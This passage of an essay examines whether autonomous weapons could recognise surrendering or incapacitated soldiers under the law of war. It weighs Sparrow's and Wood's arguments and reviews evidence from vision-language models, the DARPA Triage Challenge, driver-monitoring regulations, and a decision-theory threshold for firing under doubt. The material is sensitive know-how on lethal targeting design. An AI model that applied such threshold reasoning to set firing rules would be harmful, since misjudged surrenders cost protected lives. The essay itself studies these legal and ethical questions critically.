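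The accuracy figures for detection, pose and everyday actions therefore cannot be used to estimate how accurately a machine would recognise surrender. A useful test would need whole sequences, filmed from several angles, in which some members of a group surrender and others do not. It would also need footage of people raising their arms for unrelated reasons. Images labelled only as "hand up" or "hand down" would test recognition of the gesture alone.

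### Three intentions or one clear expression

Sparrow argues that recognising the gesture would not be enough anyway. The actions that signal surrender vary between countries and between kinds of unit, and the two sides may follow different conventions. An observer therefore has to recognise an intention, and Sparrow distinguishes three, each building on the one before:

1. the intention to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control;
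2. the intention to signal this, so that the enemy perceives it; and
3. the intention to make the signal so plain that it would be negligent or unreasonable to miss it.

Sparrow includes the third because surrender is *performative*: like a promise, it is made by expressing it. A soldier who sincerely means to stop fighting surrenders by indicating it, and the enemy may then no longer attack him. Sparrow says humans evolved a powerful ability to "read minds" in this sense. He accepts that a machine could in principle do the same, but thinks it would be extremely hard to build one that came close.

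Wood replies that this kind of criticism demands more than the law does. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses" an intention to surrender. It is up to that person to be clear, so opponents do not have to discover an intention he has not expressed. The recognised gestures also tend to leave a person unable to fight, since someone with empty hands in the air cannot fire a rifle. Wood concludes that laying down arms and raising hands form a pattern, that machines can recognise such patterns reliably, and that some weapons already do.

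His evidence for the last point is thin. A footnote refers to South Korean sentry systems that "are claimed" to demand surrender and recognise several signs of it, and cites two articles from 2015. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) also describes recognising basic signs of surrender as "not impossible", but its illustrated example is software that finds red cross markings on the tents and trucks of a military hospital.

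The two partly answer different questions, because Sparrow writes about ethics and expressly leaves legality to others. They are also closer than they seem, because a soldier who succeeds in Sparrow's third intention signals so plainly that nobody needs to reconstruct his private thoughts. Sparrow describes what a person does when he surrenders, and this does not imply that an observer must detect each intention separately.

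How a signal becomes plain is still disputed. The law prescribes no method of surrender, as Jasutis and colleagues point out, so a machine with a fixed list of gestures will miss some valid ones. Raised arms can also mean different things depending on what happened just before. Wood's argument therefore holds only if a machine can take account of context as well as posture.

Wood allows for poor information and does not expect a pilot to notice everything an infantryman would. Applied to machines, this allowance could reward a buyer for choosing a cheap sensor. Wood partly addresses this problem by treating a system's limitations as limits on where it may be used, not as an excuse. He also says that an autonomous weapon should have at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless its user deploys it in a way that prevents the issue from arising, such as for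 a single strike.

### An easy scene and a hard one

Suppose a soldier stands alone in daylight, 30 metres from a sentry camera mounted at head height. He lays his rifle on the ground, walks away from it, raises both hands and stands still.

Suppose a drone is almost directly above six soldiers in a smoky courtyard at dusk. One waves a pale cloth, and two have their hands up, although one of these two still has a rifle slung across his back. A fourth is bending over a rifle on the ground. The last two move in and out of view while someone fires from the next building.

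| Step | Lone soldier | Courtyard |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | One large figure in the open | Small figures, some behind smoke |
| Track | He never leaves the picture | Two men may reappear as new people |
| Estimate posture | Wrists are visibly above the head | Raised arms look like outstretched arms |
| Find weapons | The rifle lies well away from him | One is slung and another is within reach |
| Read the change | Each action follows in order | The bending man could be doing either of two things |
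| Attribute | Nobody else is present | The cloth may speak for one man or for all six |

Wood's account fits the case of a lone soldier. The soldier's behaviour shows all three of the intentions Sparrow describes, and the machine only has to track a short sequence of actions. He might be insincere, but Article 41 requires him to clearly express an intention to surrender and commit no hostile act, not to prove that he is sincere. Each step looks achievable with current technology, although nobody appears to have published a test of the whole sequence.

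In the courtyard, Wood's test is harder to apply. The soldier with the slung rifle may well have surrendered, because a man does not always have to drop his weapon first. A few more seconds of video might show what the bending man is doing, which requires a short-term prediction of his behaviour but no special access to his mind. The cloth is harder to interpret, because the observer has to work out what the man hopes to achieve and whether the others agree. Sparrow is right to emphasise intention here, but he may overrate the human advantage over machines. The soldiers at Goose Green and Shejaiya had the ordinary human ability to read intentions and still misjudged what they saw.

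### Context and vision-language models

Sparrow wrote in 2015 that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving system in natural light. He expected recognising surrender to remain difficult for robots for "perhaps the next several decades". *FlyPose* now finds people and estimates their poses from a drone in flight, so his statement about object recognition no longer holds. A few years after Sparrow, the legal scholar Joshua Hughes objected that deep learning, the technique behind most modern image recognition, could not comprehend context, but this objection is also outdated.

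A vision-language model processes images and text together, so it can combine what is in a picture with general knowledge. *MUCAR* (2025), a test of how such models handle ambiguity, includes a photograph of people in camouflage behind sandbags, one of them holding a white flag. The models had to choose whether a Malay phrase for raising the white flag meant surrender or only the physical act. One small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chose surrender, which was correct. Another, a version of InternVL2.5-8B, first chose the physical act but switched to surrender when it reasoned step by step. Its output described the scene as probably a paintball game, in which a white flag usually means that a team wants to stop.

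The second model used the setting to interpret the signal, an ability Hughes thought machines lacked. This was one photograph in a test about language, so it provides little evidence about reliability in combat. But these models were small even by 2025 standards, and the best models at the end of 2026 are far more capable. It is no longer reasonable to assume that machines cannot use context to interpret a surrender.

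Some robots already use a vision-language model as a second check. In *HEROIC*, the model verifies what a detector has found, while a separate process runs once a second to keep the robot at a safe distance and block unsuitable actions. A weapon could use a similar arrangement, but the check would protect a surrendering soldier only if the weapon waited for the result before firing.

Such a model still depends on what the camera records. It cannot describe a man completely hidden by smoke, and it may mistake part of the background for an arm and explain it fluently. In the courtyard, a good model could probably work out that the man with the cloth wants the shooting to stop, but it could not tell from the picture whether the people firing from the next building want the same.

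## Recognising a person who is incapacitated

A soldier knocked unconscious by a blast cannot put down his rifle or raise his hands. Article 41 protects him all the same, so an attacker has to recognise his condition without a signal from him. Often the only evidence is that he is lying still, but a soldier may also lie still because he is dead, asleep, hiding or playing dead.

*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* addresses the problem partly because a drone operator in the war between Russia and Ukraine dropped grenades on a soldier who appeared to be injured. Its sample images from drone footage show wounded or dead soldiers, and others who are hiding. A machine would have to tell these groups apart, because a soldier lying in ambush is not protected.

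| Why he is still | Is he breathing? | May the enemy attack him? |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | No | There is nobody left to attack |
| Unconscious from a wound | Yes | No |
| Asleep | Yes | Yes, according to the US manual; the ICRC commentary protects an unarmed man taken by surprise |
| Hiding or in ambush | Yes | Yes |
| Playing dead | Yes | Yes |

An attacker mainly needs to distinguish a person who is unconscious from one who is hiding or pretending, and detecting breathing is not enough because all three breathe. Distinguishing the unconscious from the dead matters much less, because neither gives the attacker a reason to fire. A medic needs to know who is alive and who will die without help. Most research on sensing a person's condition from a distance is meant to help medics, so it only partly meets the attacker's needs.

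### Wounded but still able to fight

Incapacitation means being unable to defend oneself, which can be hard to judge from how an injury looks. A man with a shattered leg may still be able to throw a grenade, and a concussion can leave someone helpless without a visible mark.

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood considers the objection that anyone should recognise that an unarmed enemy who has lost a limb is out of the fight. Wood replies that even an extreme wound does not automatically incapacitate an enemy, who may keep fighting. That is right about the law, but it doesn't fully meet the objection, which concerned an unarmed man who was not fighting.

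What an attacker should recognise also depends on what he can find out. Under the Rendulic rule, a court judges a commander on the information reasonably available to him when he acted. The rule is named after a German general whom an American tribunal tried after the Second World War. The tribunal acquitted him of needless destruction in Norway because he had honestly misjudged the military situation.

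A fast-jet pilot who strafes a trench twice has almost no way of knowing whom the first pass wounded. The First Geneva Convention requires armies to search for and collect the wounded without delay, but Wood reads this as requiring only what a reasonable commander could do, which is less than searching at every moment.

Wood says weapon makers can either build a weapon that recognises incapacitation or limit it to attacking enemies who are clearly not incapacitated. The second option is easier for a machine, which could look for a man aiming a rifle or running between positions instead of having to determine why a man is lying down. The weapon would then spare an unconscious soldier, but it would also spare a soldier lying in ambush until he moved, and an army may be unwilling to give up the chance to shoot first.

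### Heartbeat and breathing

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran a three-year Triage Challenge for robots and drones that find casualties and assess their injuries. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing et al., 2025) describes the University of Pennsylvania's entry. A drone finds people from above, then wheeled robots drive up to each person and record for ten to fifteen seconds. The wheeled robots measure vital signs because they are steadier than a drone.

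The team tried three ways of measuring heart rate. One relies on tiny changes in skin colour as blood pulses through the face or hands. It often took about 45 seconds per reading and frequently failed when the camera had no clear view of skin, which would be a problem with soldiers in helmets and gloves.

The second was a neural network that had performed well on public datasets. Its readings looked reasonable beside those from a chest belt, and the team used it in the first year of the competition. Further analysis suggested that it tended to output 72 to 78 beats per minute regardless of the true rate. That is often close for a healthy volunteer at rest, but the network could also report a normal pulse for someone who was in shock or dead.

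The third method, radar, detects the small chest movements caused by a heartbeat. It gave promising results when the person kept still, as an unconscious person does. Other movement masked the signal, so the robot used a loudspeaker to ask casualties not to move.

Breathing moves the chest more and is easier to measure. A thermal camera aimed at the air around the nose and mouth agreed with a chest sensor about 90 percent of the time, indoors and outdoors. It needed a clear view of the face, and the person's skin and breath had to differ from the surrounding temperature by at least 5°F (about 3°C). An *event camera*, which records changes in brightness instead of whole frames, measured breathing rate to within four breaths per minute when people kept still, but even a twitch could spoil the reading. An adult at rest takes roughly 12 to 20 breaths a minute, so an error of four is large for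 medical use but small enough to show that someone is alive.

Researchers have measured breathing from the air only at short range. In 2019 Ali Al-Naji and colleagues used video from a hovering drone to tell eight living people from a mannequin by their chest movements, from 4 to 8 metres away. A conscious enemy that close could shoot the drone down. Drones usually look for people from much higher up, where chest movements would be far harder to see.

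### Bleeding and alertness

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether software could recognise injuries in photographs. They dressed volunteers and manikins as casualties, using make-up for the wounds, and collected images of roughly 500 "victims". They then used three kinds of model to answer yes-or-no questions about each one.

On severe bleeding, the models were right 43.9, 47.8 and 50.5 percent of the time. Random guessing would score about 50 percent. The models did better on head injuries, where the best one reached 83.5 percent.

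Alertness is closer to the condition described in Article 41. A small vision-language model judged from the eyes whether a casualty was alert and was right 80.6 percent of the time, while the other two models were right about 57 percent of the time. The robots also listened for coherent speech and tracked the person's joints over three frames to detect movement. But alertness doesn't always match the ability to fight. A man with two broken arms may be awake but helpless, and a man waiting in ambush can appear unresponsive by keeping his eyes shut and saying nothing.

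*ATRACT* combined drone video with sensors worn on the body. Healthy young cadets acted out six scripts: an injured arm, an injured head, limping, walking and then collapsing, crawling, and running. The software identified the script in 71.4 percent of cases from video alone, and in 85.7 percent when it also had heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. Almost every accuracy figure in the study is a multiple of one seventh, so the test may have used as few as seven clips. In that case, the improvement would be only one more correct answer.

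The readings were also partly artificial. The cadets were only pretending to be hurt and their hearts were healthy, so for three of the six scripts a generative model altered their data to resemble data from intensive-care patients. None of the scripts included a person simply lying still. The method also depends on worn sensors, and an army cannot rely on enemy soldiers to wear them.

### The results of the Triage Challenge

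The 2025 round had two scenarios, a daytime air crash and a night-time attack on a convoy, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. Teams earned points for each part of an injury they identified correctly and lost points for wrong answers. DARPA's published scores varied widely between the two runs. The winning team, DART, scored 536 in one and 192 in the other, while UAS-DTU scored 109 and 278 in the same runs. Pennsylvania's team, PRONTO, came fourth.

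The final took place in Texas from 5 to 13 November 2026. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* sets out four tests that came first:

- Machines had 15 minutes to find as many casualties as possible, and each report of a casualty who wasn't there cost points.
- They had five minutes to pick out the severely injured, whose positions they already knew.
- They identified injuries, judged how responsive each casualty was and decided who needed evacuation first.
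- In an optional test, they measured heart and breathing rates from a distance, for casualties who were moving to different degrees.

The championship then paired machines with human medics. Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, reports that the University of Maryland's team, RoboScout, won the $1.5 million grand prize with custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots. The scene was an open-air market after a tornado, with 54 simulated casualties. Some lay in collapsed buildings and basements or sat slumped in cars, while others walked around asking for help.

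RoboScout's win shows that robots can help medics find and sort casualties in a large and confusing scene. It doesn't give an error rate for recognising incapacitation, because the championship score combined finding, sorting, treating and evacuating people. The competition also didn't test whether robots can detect feigned injury, since it rewarded them for classifying healthy volunteers in make-up as injured.

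### Enemies who cannot harm the machine

A healthy, armed soldier may also be unable to defend himself if his opponent is strong enough. Umbrello and Wood, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, argue that such a soldier should sometimes count as hors de combat. They start from the ICRC commentary, under which a "defenceless adversary" is hors de combat whether or not he has laid down his arms.

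Umbrello and Wood set their main example in the Gulf War. A Coalition tank brigade, alone in the desert, meets an Iraqi platoon that has rifles but no anti-tank weapons and no visible radio. The Iraqis could fire at the tanks all day without effect. Umbrello and Wood argue that the crews may drive on, disarm the Iraqis or take them prisoner, but may not kill them. If the crews order the Iraqis to throw down their rifles, the Iraqis must obey or become lawful targets again.

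Now suppose Coalition infantry are walking beside the tanks. The Iraqis are even more outgunned than before, but they could kill some of the infantry, so the tanks are allowed to attack them. Umbrello and Wood conclude that the commentary should say "powerless" instead of "defenceless". In their view, a soldier is out of the fight when he cannot harm his enemy, even if he is healthy and armed.

They apply the same reasoning to an autonomous Reaper drone on its way to strike an insurgent leader. The drone passes over a company of armed fighters in the hills who have no means of hitting it. The fighters are arguably powerless, so the drone may not attack them. It would be allowed to if it were escorting a team of Navy SEALs on the ground. The fighters are the same in both cases, so the drone could not tell whether they were powerless from camera footage of them alone. It would also have to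 know its own vulnerabilities, the range of the enemy's weapons and who else was within that range.

Umbrello and Wood think present technology cannot make such fine judgments. They also doubt that one rule could suit every machine, since fighters who could not damage an armoured vehicle may still threaten a lightly built drone. They want commanders to keep the power to adjust a weapon's targeting rules as conditions change, for example when an army moves from fighting its way into a city to occupying it.

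An obvious objection is that armies use artillery and air power in order to strike without being struck back. Replacing "defenceless" with "powerless" partly answers this, because the people aircraft attack often threaten troops on the ground and so are not powerless.

A military train carrying tanks and their crews far from the front is a harder case. The crews can't harm anyone today, but the law lets the enemy bomb the train. Umbrello and Wood admit they have no direct answer. They point out that the law is already inconsistent, since it protects a soldier knocked unconscious by a wound but not one asleep in his barracks. They add that if the enemy had destroyed every bridge between the train and the front, the crews should count as out of the fight, at least while the bridges were sure to stay down.

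The train shows that the law allows attacks on soldiers for what they may do later. The fighters in the hills can't hurt the drone, but they might attack a village the next day. Umbrello and Wood accept in a note that people in a position to harm others may be lawful targets. Almost any armed company is in that position, so this exception leaves little of the rule. The rule would also give a commander who wanted to attack the fighters a reason to send his own soldiers within their range.

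Wood now disputes the starting point, the commentary's position, calling it "arguably incorrect" in an endnote to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He writes that an unarmed person can still kill and that no amount of firepower can make an enemy stop fighting, because the enemy can choose to keep fighting until someone detains or incapacitates him. This is convincing about unarmed soldiers in general, but less so about the platoon in the desert, whose decision to fight on would make no difference to the tanks.

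The original argument overstates what existing law requires, but a narrower version is sound. A soldier under fire may have to shoot before he can tell whether the man in front of him is unconscious, but a machine can take fifteen seconds to check whether a man is moving if nobody nearby can damage it and it has no one to protect.

### When the driver stops responding

In a car that can steer itself, the person who may be incapacitated is the driver, who is also in charge of the car. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. The driver must be able to take over when prompted, so the car has to keep checking that the driver can do so.

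1. The car treats the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls, have shown within the last 30 seconds that he is available.
2. As soon as it lacks those signs, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must demand that he take over.
3. The demand becomes more insistent within four seconds. If he still does not respond, the car may begin an emergency stop, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began.
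4. The car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

If a manufacturer used the full time allowed for the first two steps and then began the stop as early as the third permits, the car would start braking 55 seconds after the driver's last sign of activity. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation now allows, it would have travelled about two kilometres by then. Braking would take another nine seconds and about 160 metres.

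The car should stop whether the driver has fainted, fallen asleep or had a stroke, so it doesn't have to determine which. It can also prompt him to respond. A conscious driver has good reason to answer, so his silence is strong evidence that something is wrong. Silence is much weaker evidence when a drone calls out to a soldier in hiding, because he has good reason to keep quiet.

The two sets of rules also start from opposite presumptions. Without evidence to the contrary, the car treats the driver as unable to take over, while the law of war presumes that an enemy combatant is a threat. A needless stop on a motorway is dangerous, but the car gives the driver several chances to prevent one, whereas an unconscious soldier can't correct a mistake about him.

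Simpler driver-assistance systems that require hands on the wheel show that switching off can be the wrong response. Under UN Regulation No. 79, a lane-keeping system must give a visual warning after at most 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, and add a sound after at most 30. It must switch itself off no later than 30 seconds after the sound begins. This works for a careless driver, who will take the wheel, but if the driver is unconscious, it leaves a moving car with nobody steering. The regulation now also provides for a separate function that brings the car to a safe stop after confirming that the driver is unresponsive.

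These requirements don't show how often cars recognise a real medical emergency. In a well-known failure in November 2018, before the newer rules, the California Highway Patrol found a Tesla travelling at about 70 miles per hour with a driver who appeared to be asleep. Officers suspected that its driver-assistance system was on, so one drove in front and gradually slowed down until the Tesla stopped behind him, about seven miles later.

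### When a principal loses capacity

The law of agency deals with a similar situation between people. It governs anyone who acts for someone else, the *principal*, as a solicitor does for a client. A principal who becomes mentally incapable can no longer give instructions or withdraw earlier ones.

Under the older rule, an agent's authority ended when the principal lost mental capacity, even if the agent did not know. In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors kept defending a lawsuit, not knowing that their client had become of unsound mind. The English Court of Appeal held that they no longer had authority to act for him and ordered them to pay the other side's costs.

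American law has moved away from this. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary by the American Law Institute, a principal's loss of capacity ends the agent's authority only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found the principal incapable. A lawyer whose client is unconscious for an afternoon therefore keeps his authority.

Under the older rule, incapacity ended the agent's permission immediately, and the agent bore the risk of not knowing. Under the newer rule, the permission ends only once the agent has notice of the incapacity. Article 41 falls between the two because it binds an attacker who should have recognised that a person was incapacitated, but not one who had no means of knowing.

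A principal can also decide in advance what should happen if he loses capacity. A *durable* power of attorney stays in force when he does, and people often sign one so that somebody can pay their bills and manage their property if they fall seriously ill. The same person might reasonably want a software agent to keep paying the rent while he is in a coma, and his car to pull over if he faints at the wheel.

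## Deciding when the evidence of surrender is uncertain

An attacker who cannot tell whether someone has surrendered still has to decide whether to fire. Better sensors reduce the doubt but never remove it, so anyone who fights, or programs a machine to fight, needs a rule for acting on evidence that may be wrong.

### The trade-off between two errors

Recognition software typically gives each person a score and reports a surrender if the score passes a threshold. A low threshold catches hesitant or half-hidden surrenders but also flags soldiers who are waving to a friend or running away. In *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, Buchan (2018) found from state practice that states do not treat retreat as surrender, so flagging a fleeing soldier is a false alarm. A higher threshold removes many of these false alarms but misses more real surrenders. An engineer can reduce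 both errors at once only with a better detector or a better view.

Suppose a weapon encounters 1,000 enemy soldiers, 20 of whom are surrendering. Its detector recognises 95 percent of surrenders and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the other 980 soldiers. It will recognise 19 surrenders, miss one, and raise about 10 false alarms. Although the detector classifies about 99 percent of the soldiers correctly, about a third of those it reports as surrendering are not surrendering.

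The share of alerts that are real depends heavily on how common surrender is. If 200 of the 1,000 were surrendering, 96 percent of the alerts would be real, but if only two were, about 16 percent would be. Since surrenders come in clusters, as Lehmann and Zhukov found, an alert is more likely to be real in some weeks of a war than in others. It is less likely to be real if the enemy often feigns surrender.

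A false alarm produces an alert that someone can check, but a missed surrender does not. Sparrow points out that a human supervisor can therefore catch missed surrenders only if the weapon needs permission before every attack, not just in the cases it flags as doubtful.

### Setting the threshold by its costs

Decision theory offers a way to choose the threshold. Let p be the probability that a person has surrendered, s the cost of sparing an active fighter, and k the cost of attacking someone who has surrendered. Holding fire is a mistake only if the person is still fighting, so its expected cost is (1 − p)s. Firing is a mistake only if he has surrendered, so its expected cost is pk. The attacker should hold fire when

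(1 − p)s ≤ pk, which rearranges to p ≥ s / (s + k).

If attacking a soldier who has surrendered is as bad as sparing one who is still fighting, the attacker should hold fire when the chance of surrender is above 50 percent. If it is twenty times worse, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 5 percent, so the attacker should often spare people who are probably still fighting. In the example, the chance of surrender after an alert is 66 percent, so the weapon should hold fire. Without an alert, the chance is about 0.1 percent, and the weapon may attack.

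The costs also determine how sensitive the detector should be. The table compares three invented settings for the same 1,000 soldiers, with total costs in multiples of s.

| Setting | Surrenders recognised | False-alarm rate | Average missed surrenders | False alarms | Cost if k = 20s | Cost if k = 100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 4 | 1 | 81 | 401 |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 1 | 10 | 30 | 110 |
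| Lenient | 99% | 5% | 0.2 | 49 | 53 | 69 |

The middle setting is cheapest when k is twenty times s, and the lenient one when k is a hundred times s.

Nobody knows these numbers precisely. A detector's score is not a probability until engineers have checked it against real outcomes, and a check made at one site may not hold at another. At new sites, Venkat and Anjali's person detector produced up to 3.4 times as many false detections as they had aimed for. If the false-alarm rate in the example tripled, only about 40 percent of alerts would be real. The formula also assumes that the attacker must choose immediately between firing and sparing. When the attacker can safely watch for another five seconds, doing so will often be better than either.

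### When surrender is clear

Many lawyers and ethicists accept that soldiers must act despite doubt but reject this kind of weighing once a surrender is clear. The formula shows why they worry. If letting one active fighter escape could lose a battle, a commander might set s at 99 times k. The threshold would then be 99 percent, and the formula would allow him to shoot a man who was 98 percent likely to have surrendered.

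The formula also leaves out the burdens of sparing someone who really has surrendered. Prisoners need guards, slow an advance and sometimes escape. A commander who included those burdens might conclude that it was better to kill them.

The law does not let him make that calculation. In the trial of Lothar Rendulic and other German generals, which gave the Rendulic rule its name, the American tribunal also held that military necessity does not justify breaking a positive rule, even if obeying the rule means losing a battle or a war (United Nations War Crimes Commission, *The Hostages Trial*, 1949). The tribunal was discussing the treatment of people under occupation, but Article 41 also contains no exception for military need.

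The ethical objection is that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked, even if the attack would benefit others. Sparrow extends this objection to calculations of risk. If the duty to take precautions is owed to each person whose life is at stake, the user of a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area may not satisfy it by calculating before launch that the weapon is unlikely to hit anyone who has surrendered. No human has checked whether the particular person it attacks has surrendered, and the weapon cannot reliably do so. Sparrow leaves open whether the duty is owed to each person individually.

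These objections rule out weighing a known surrender against military gain, but a threshold is still needed when the evidence is uncertain. A soldier who fires when he is "fairly sure" also uses one, even if he never states it. The consequences of attacking or holding fire can reasonably help to decide how much doubt should stop an attack, as long as no military gain permits an attack on someone whom a reasonable observer would recognise as having surrendered.

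### Three standards for a machine

How many missed surrenders should anyone tolerate from a machine? Sparrow sets out three possible standards and links each to a moral theory.

The least demanding standard is how soldiers actually perform, including those who are negligent or do not bother to look. It suits consequentialists, who judge the rules of war by their results, because a machine that did better than soldiers would save lives if it replaced them in the same role. Trabucco and Heller argue in *Beyond the Ban* (2022) that if machines obeyed the law better than soldiers do, banning them would mean preferring more deaths to fewer. That holds only if the number of attacks stays the same. An army that halved its rate of missed surrenders but used cheap drones to attack three times as often would kill 50 percent more surrendering people.

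Under the *reasonable expectation* standard, a machine must do as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check whether an enemy is surrendering. Sparrow associates this standard with Kantian ethics and other duty-based theories. The idea is that an army owes a surrendering enemy no less when it sends a robot than when it sends a person.

The most demanding standard is near perfection. Its supporters say that whether a soldier deserves blame depends on whether he made a reasonable effort, but that his obligation is never to attack someone who has surrendered. Human senses and attention limit what we can fairly ask of a soldier, while a machine's performance has no obvious upper limit. Sparrow calls this argument more contentious but arguable, and does not choose among the three standards.

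The detector in the example misses one surrender in twenty, so it does not meet a standard of near perfection. Nobody can say whether it does as well as soldiers, because nobody has measured how many surrenders soldiers miss. An average miss rate also does not show whether the detector meets the reasonable expectation standard, because it matters which surrenders it misses. A machine might miss fewer surrenders overall than a careful soldier but still occasionally shoot a man standing in clear daylight with his hands up, whom any careful soldier would have spared.

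Of the three, reasonable expectation is closest to Article 41, which protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. Near perfection would also be hard to demonstrate. If a machine recognised all of 300 independent test surrenders, its makers could say with 95 percent confidence only that it misses fewer than about 1 percent under those conditions. Showing a miss rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

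### The Rendulic rule and the choice of sensors

The Rendulic rule judges people on the information reasonably available when they acted. It comes from a retreat that began after Finland made a separate peace with the Soviet Union in September 1944, forcing Rendulic to withdraw his army into Norway. He knew Soviet troops could pursue him by land or come ashore behind him. Germany recalled his four best divisions in October, and the cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. Expecting an attack, he destroyed housing, bridges, roads and ports throughout the province of Finnmark.

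The Soviet forces did not follow as far as he had expected. The tribunal accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction might well have been unnecessary. But it judged the situation "as it appeared to the defendant at the time" and acquitted him on that charge. Several states endorsed the same approach when they ratified Additional Protocol I.

The Rendulic rule excuses some mistakes of fact, but does not let a commander set the law aside. The Hague Regulations allowed Rendulic to destroy property if the war urgently required it, so the tribunal asked whether he honestly believed the Soviet advance made this necessary. Article 41 requires more than honesty, since it also covers surrenders that the attacker carelessly overlooked.

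Suppose a manufacturer leaves a thermal camera out of an autonomous weapon to save money, and the weapon kills a man who had surrendered in the dark. No one could have seen him with the sensors on board. The manufacturer might argue that no law requires an army to buy the best equipment, and that an artillery shell has no camera. Wood argues similarly in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that a method of attack is not unlawful merely because it makes an enemy's status hard to determine. He would allow even very limited systems on missions important enough to justify the risk.

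The tribunal that acquitted Rendulic also limited this defence. It held that a general in charge of occupied territory must demand further reports if those he receives are inadequate, and that if he does not, he is "in no position to plead his own dereliction as a defence". The judge advocate in the von Ruchteschell case took a similar view of a captain who prevented his victims from signalling. Neither case involved the design of a weapon, and no court seems to have decided whether the same limit applies there.

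The best answer depends on when the designer acted. A soldier may have two seconds and a poor view, but a designer has months to run tests, so the information reasonably available to him includes how often the weapon fails to recognize a surrender at night. He can therefore rely on the Rendulic rule for failures that proper testing would not have revealed, but not for detection limits that he chose and could have measured.

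The same reasoning applies to the commander who deploys the weapon. Wood argues that a machine only executes a process, so any breach of the law must trace back to a human choice. If the manufacturer has told the commander that the weapon cannot detect raised hands after dark, he knows this when he deploys it at night. If the manufacturer hid this limitation, the commander may have an excuse that the manufacturer lacks.

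### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, anyone whose civilian status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts explain in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" to avoid confusion with the presumption in Article 45 that certain captured people are prisoners of war until a tribunal decides. Some delegations also wanted wording a soldier could easily understand.

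States differ over how much doubt triggers the rule. Britain requires "substantial doubt". Norway's military manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking, which resembles the cost formula without the numbers.

Article 50, as worded, does not cover a uniformed soldier who may be surrendering, because he is plainly not a civilian and the doubt is about whether he has left the fight. Article 45 does not cover him either, because it applies after capture. For a soldier in this position, Article 41 provides no presumption, only a test of what the attacker should have recognised.

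Buchan argues that a person who demonstrates an intention to surrender creates a rebuttable presumption that he is out of the fight. The attacker then needs evidence of a hostile act or an attempted escape before he may fire. This presumption does not resolve doubt about whether the person made a gesture of surrender at all.

The doubt rule has more effect in wars where fighters do not wear uniforms. A man in ordinary clothes with his hands raised may be a surrendering insurgent or a frightened civilian, and an attacker who cannot tell which must treat him as a civilian. Wood accepts that in such wars soldiers and machines will often have to hold fire until someone takes part in the fighting.

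Until July 2023, the US Law of War Manual rejected any presumption of civilian status, partly because such a presumption would demand more certainty than combat allows. According to the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the revised text describes a legal duty to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

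The new text refers to people who are "protected", not only to civilians, so it could be read to include soldiers who have surrendered. But an enemy uniform would normally be enough to rebut the presumption, and it is unclear from the passage whether the presumption applies again when the soldier raises his hands. The passage also sets no required degree of certainty. In another post in Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision* series, a lawyer who advised on targeting before the change objects that doubt almost always exists, so advisers need to know how much evidence overcomes the presumption, as does an engineer who has to set a threshold.

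### How often people get it wrong

Trabucco and Heller complain that critics closely examine the limits of machines but take human judgment for granted. They cite research that attributes nearly half of the civilian casualties in the war in Afghanistan to misidentification. In the Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 percent of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles the United States lost.

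Psychology helps explain such mistakes. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear impair judgment. Gunners who expect to meet the enemy are more likely to identify an unknown vehicle as hostile. Experiments have also found that people holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands.

Several of these factors may have combined in one incident in Afghanistan, where American soldiers saw a group of women and girls cutting grass. Enemy forces had attacked Americans in the area before. The women had taken off their headscarves to carry the grass, so the soldiers thought they were men, and mistook their sickles for guns. The soldiers killed one of them and injured four.

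None of these figures is an error rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many people soldiers identified correctly as well as how many they misidentified. The proportion of vehicles lost to friendly fire is so high partly because other causes destroyed only eight. The figures also leave out missed surrenders, and even the records of the dead are incomplete. *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps* (Zahn, 2026) reports that the US military has not accounted for dozens of civilian victims from 2025.

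Trabucco and Heller propose breaking each legal duty into specific tasks and measuring how well soldiers and machines perform them. They expect machines to do better in at least some situations, and think machines will eventually be well able to recognise surrender, if they are not already. Their evidence on perception is indirect. It includes a security system that is nearly 95 percent accurate at detecting weapons on people passing through a doorway, which is a much easier setting than a battlefield.

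They also say that a machine will not take people for enemies just because enemies are expected. That is too optimistic, because engineers can build the same expectation into a detector by tuning it on the assumption that surrender is rare. If an army installs that detector in a thousand drones, all of them may make the same mistake.

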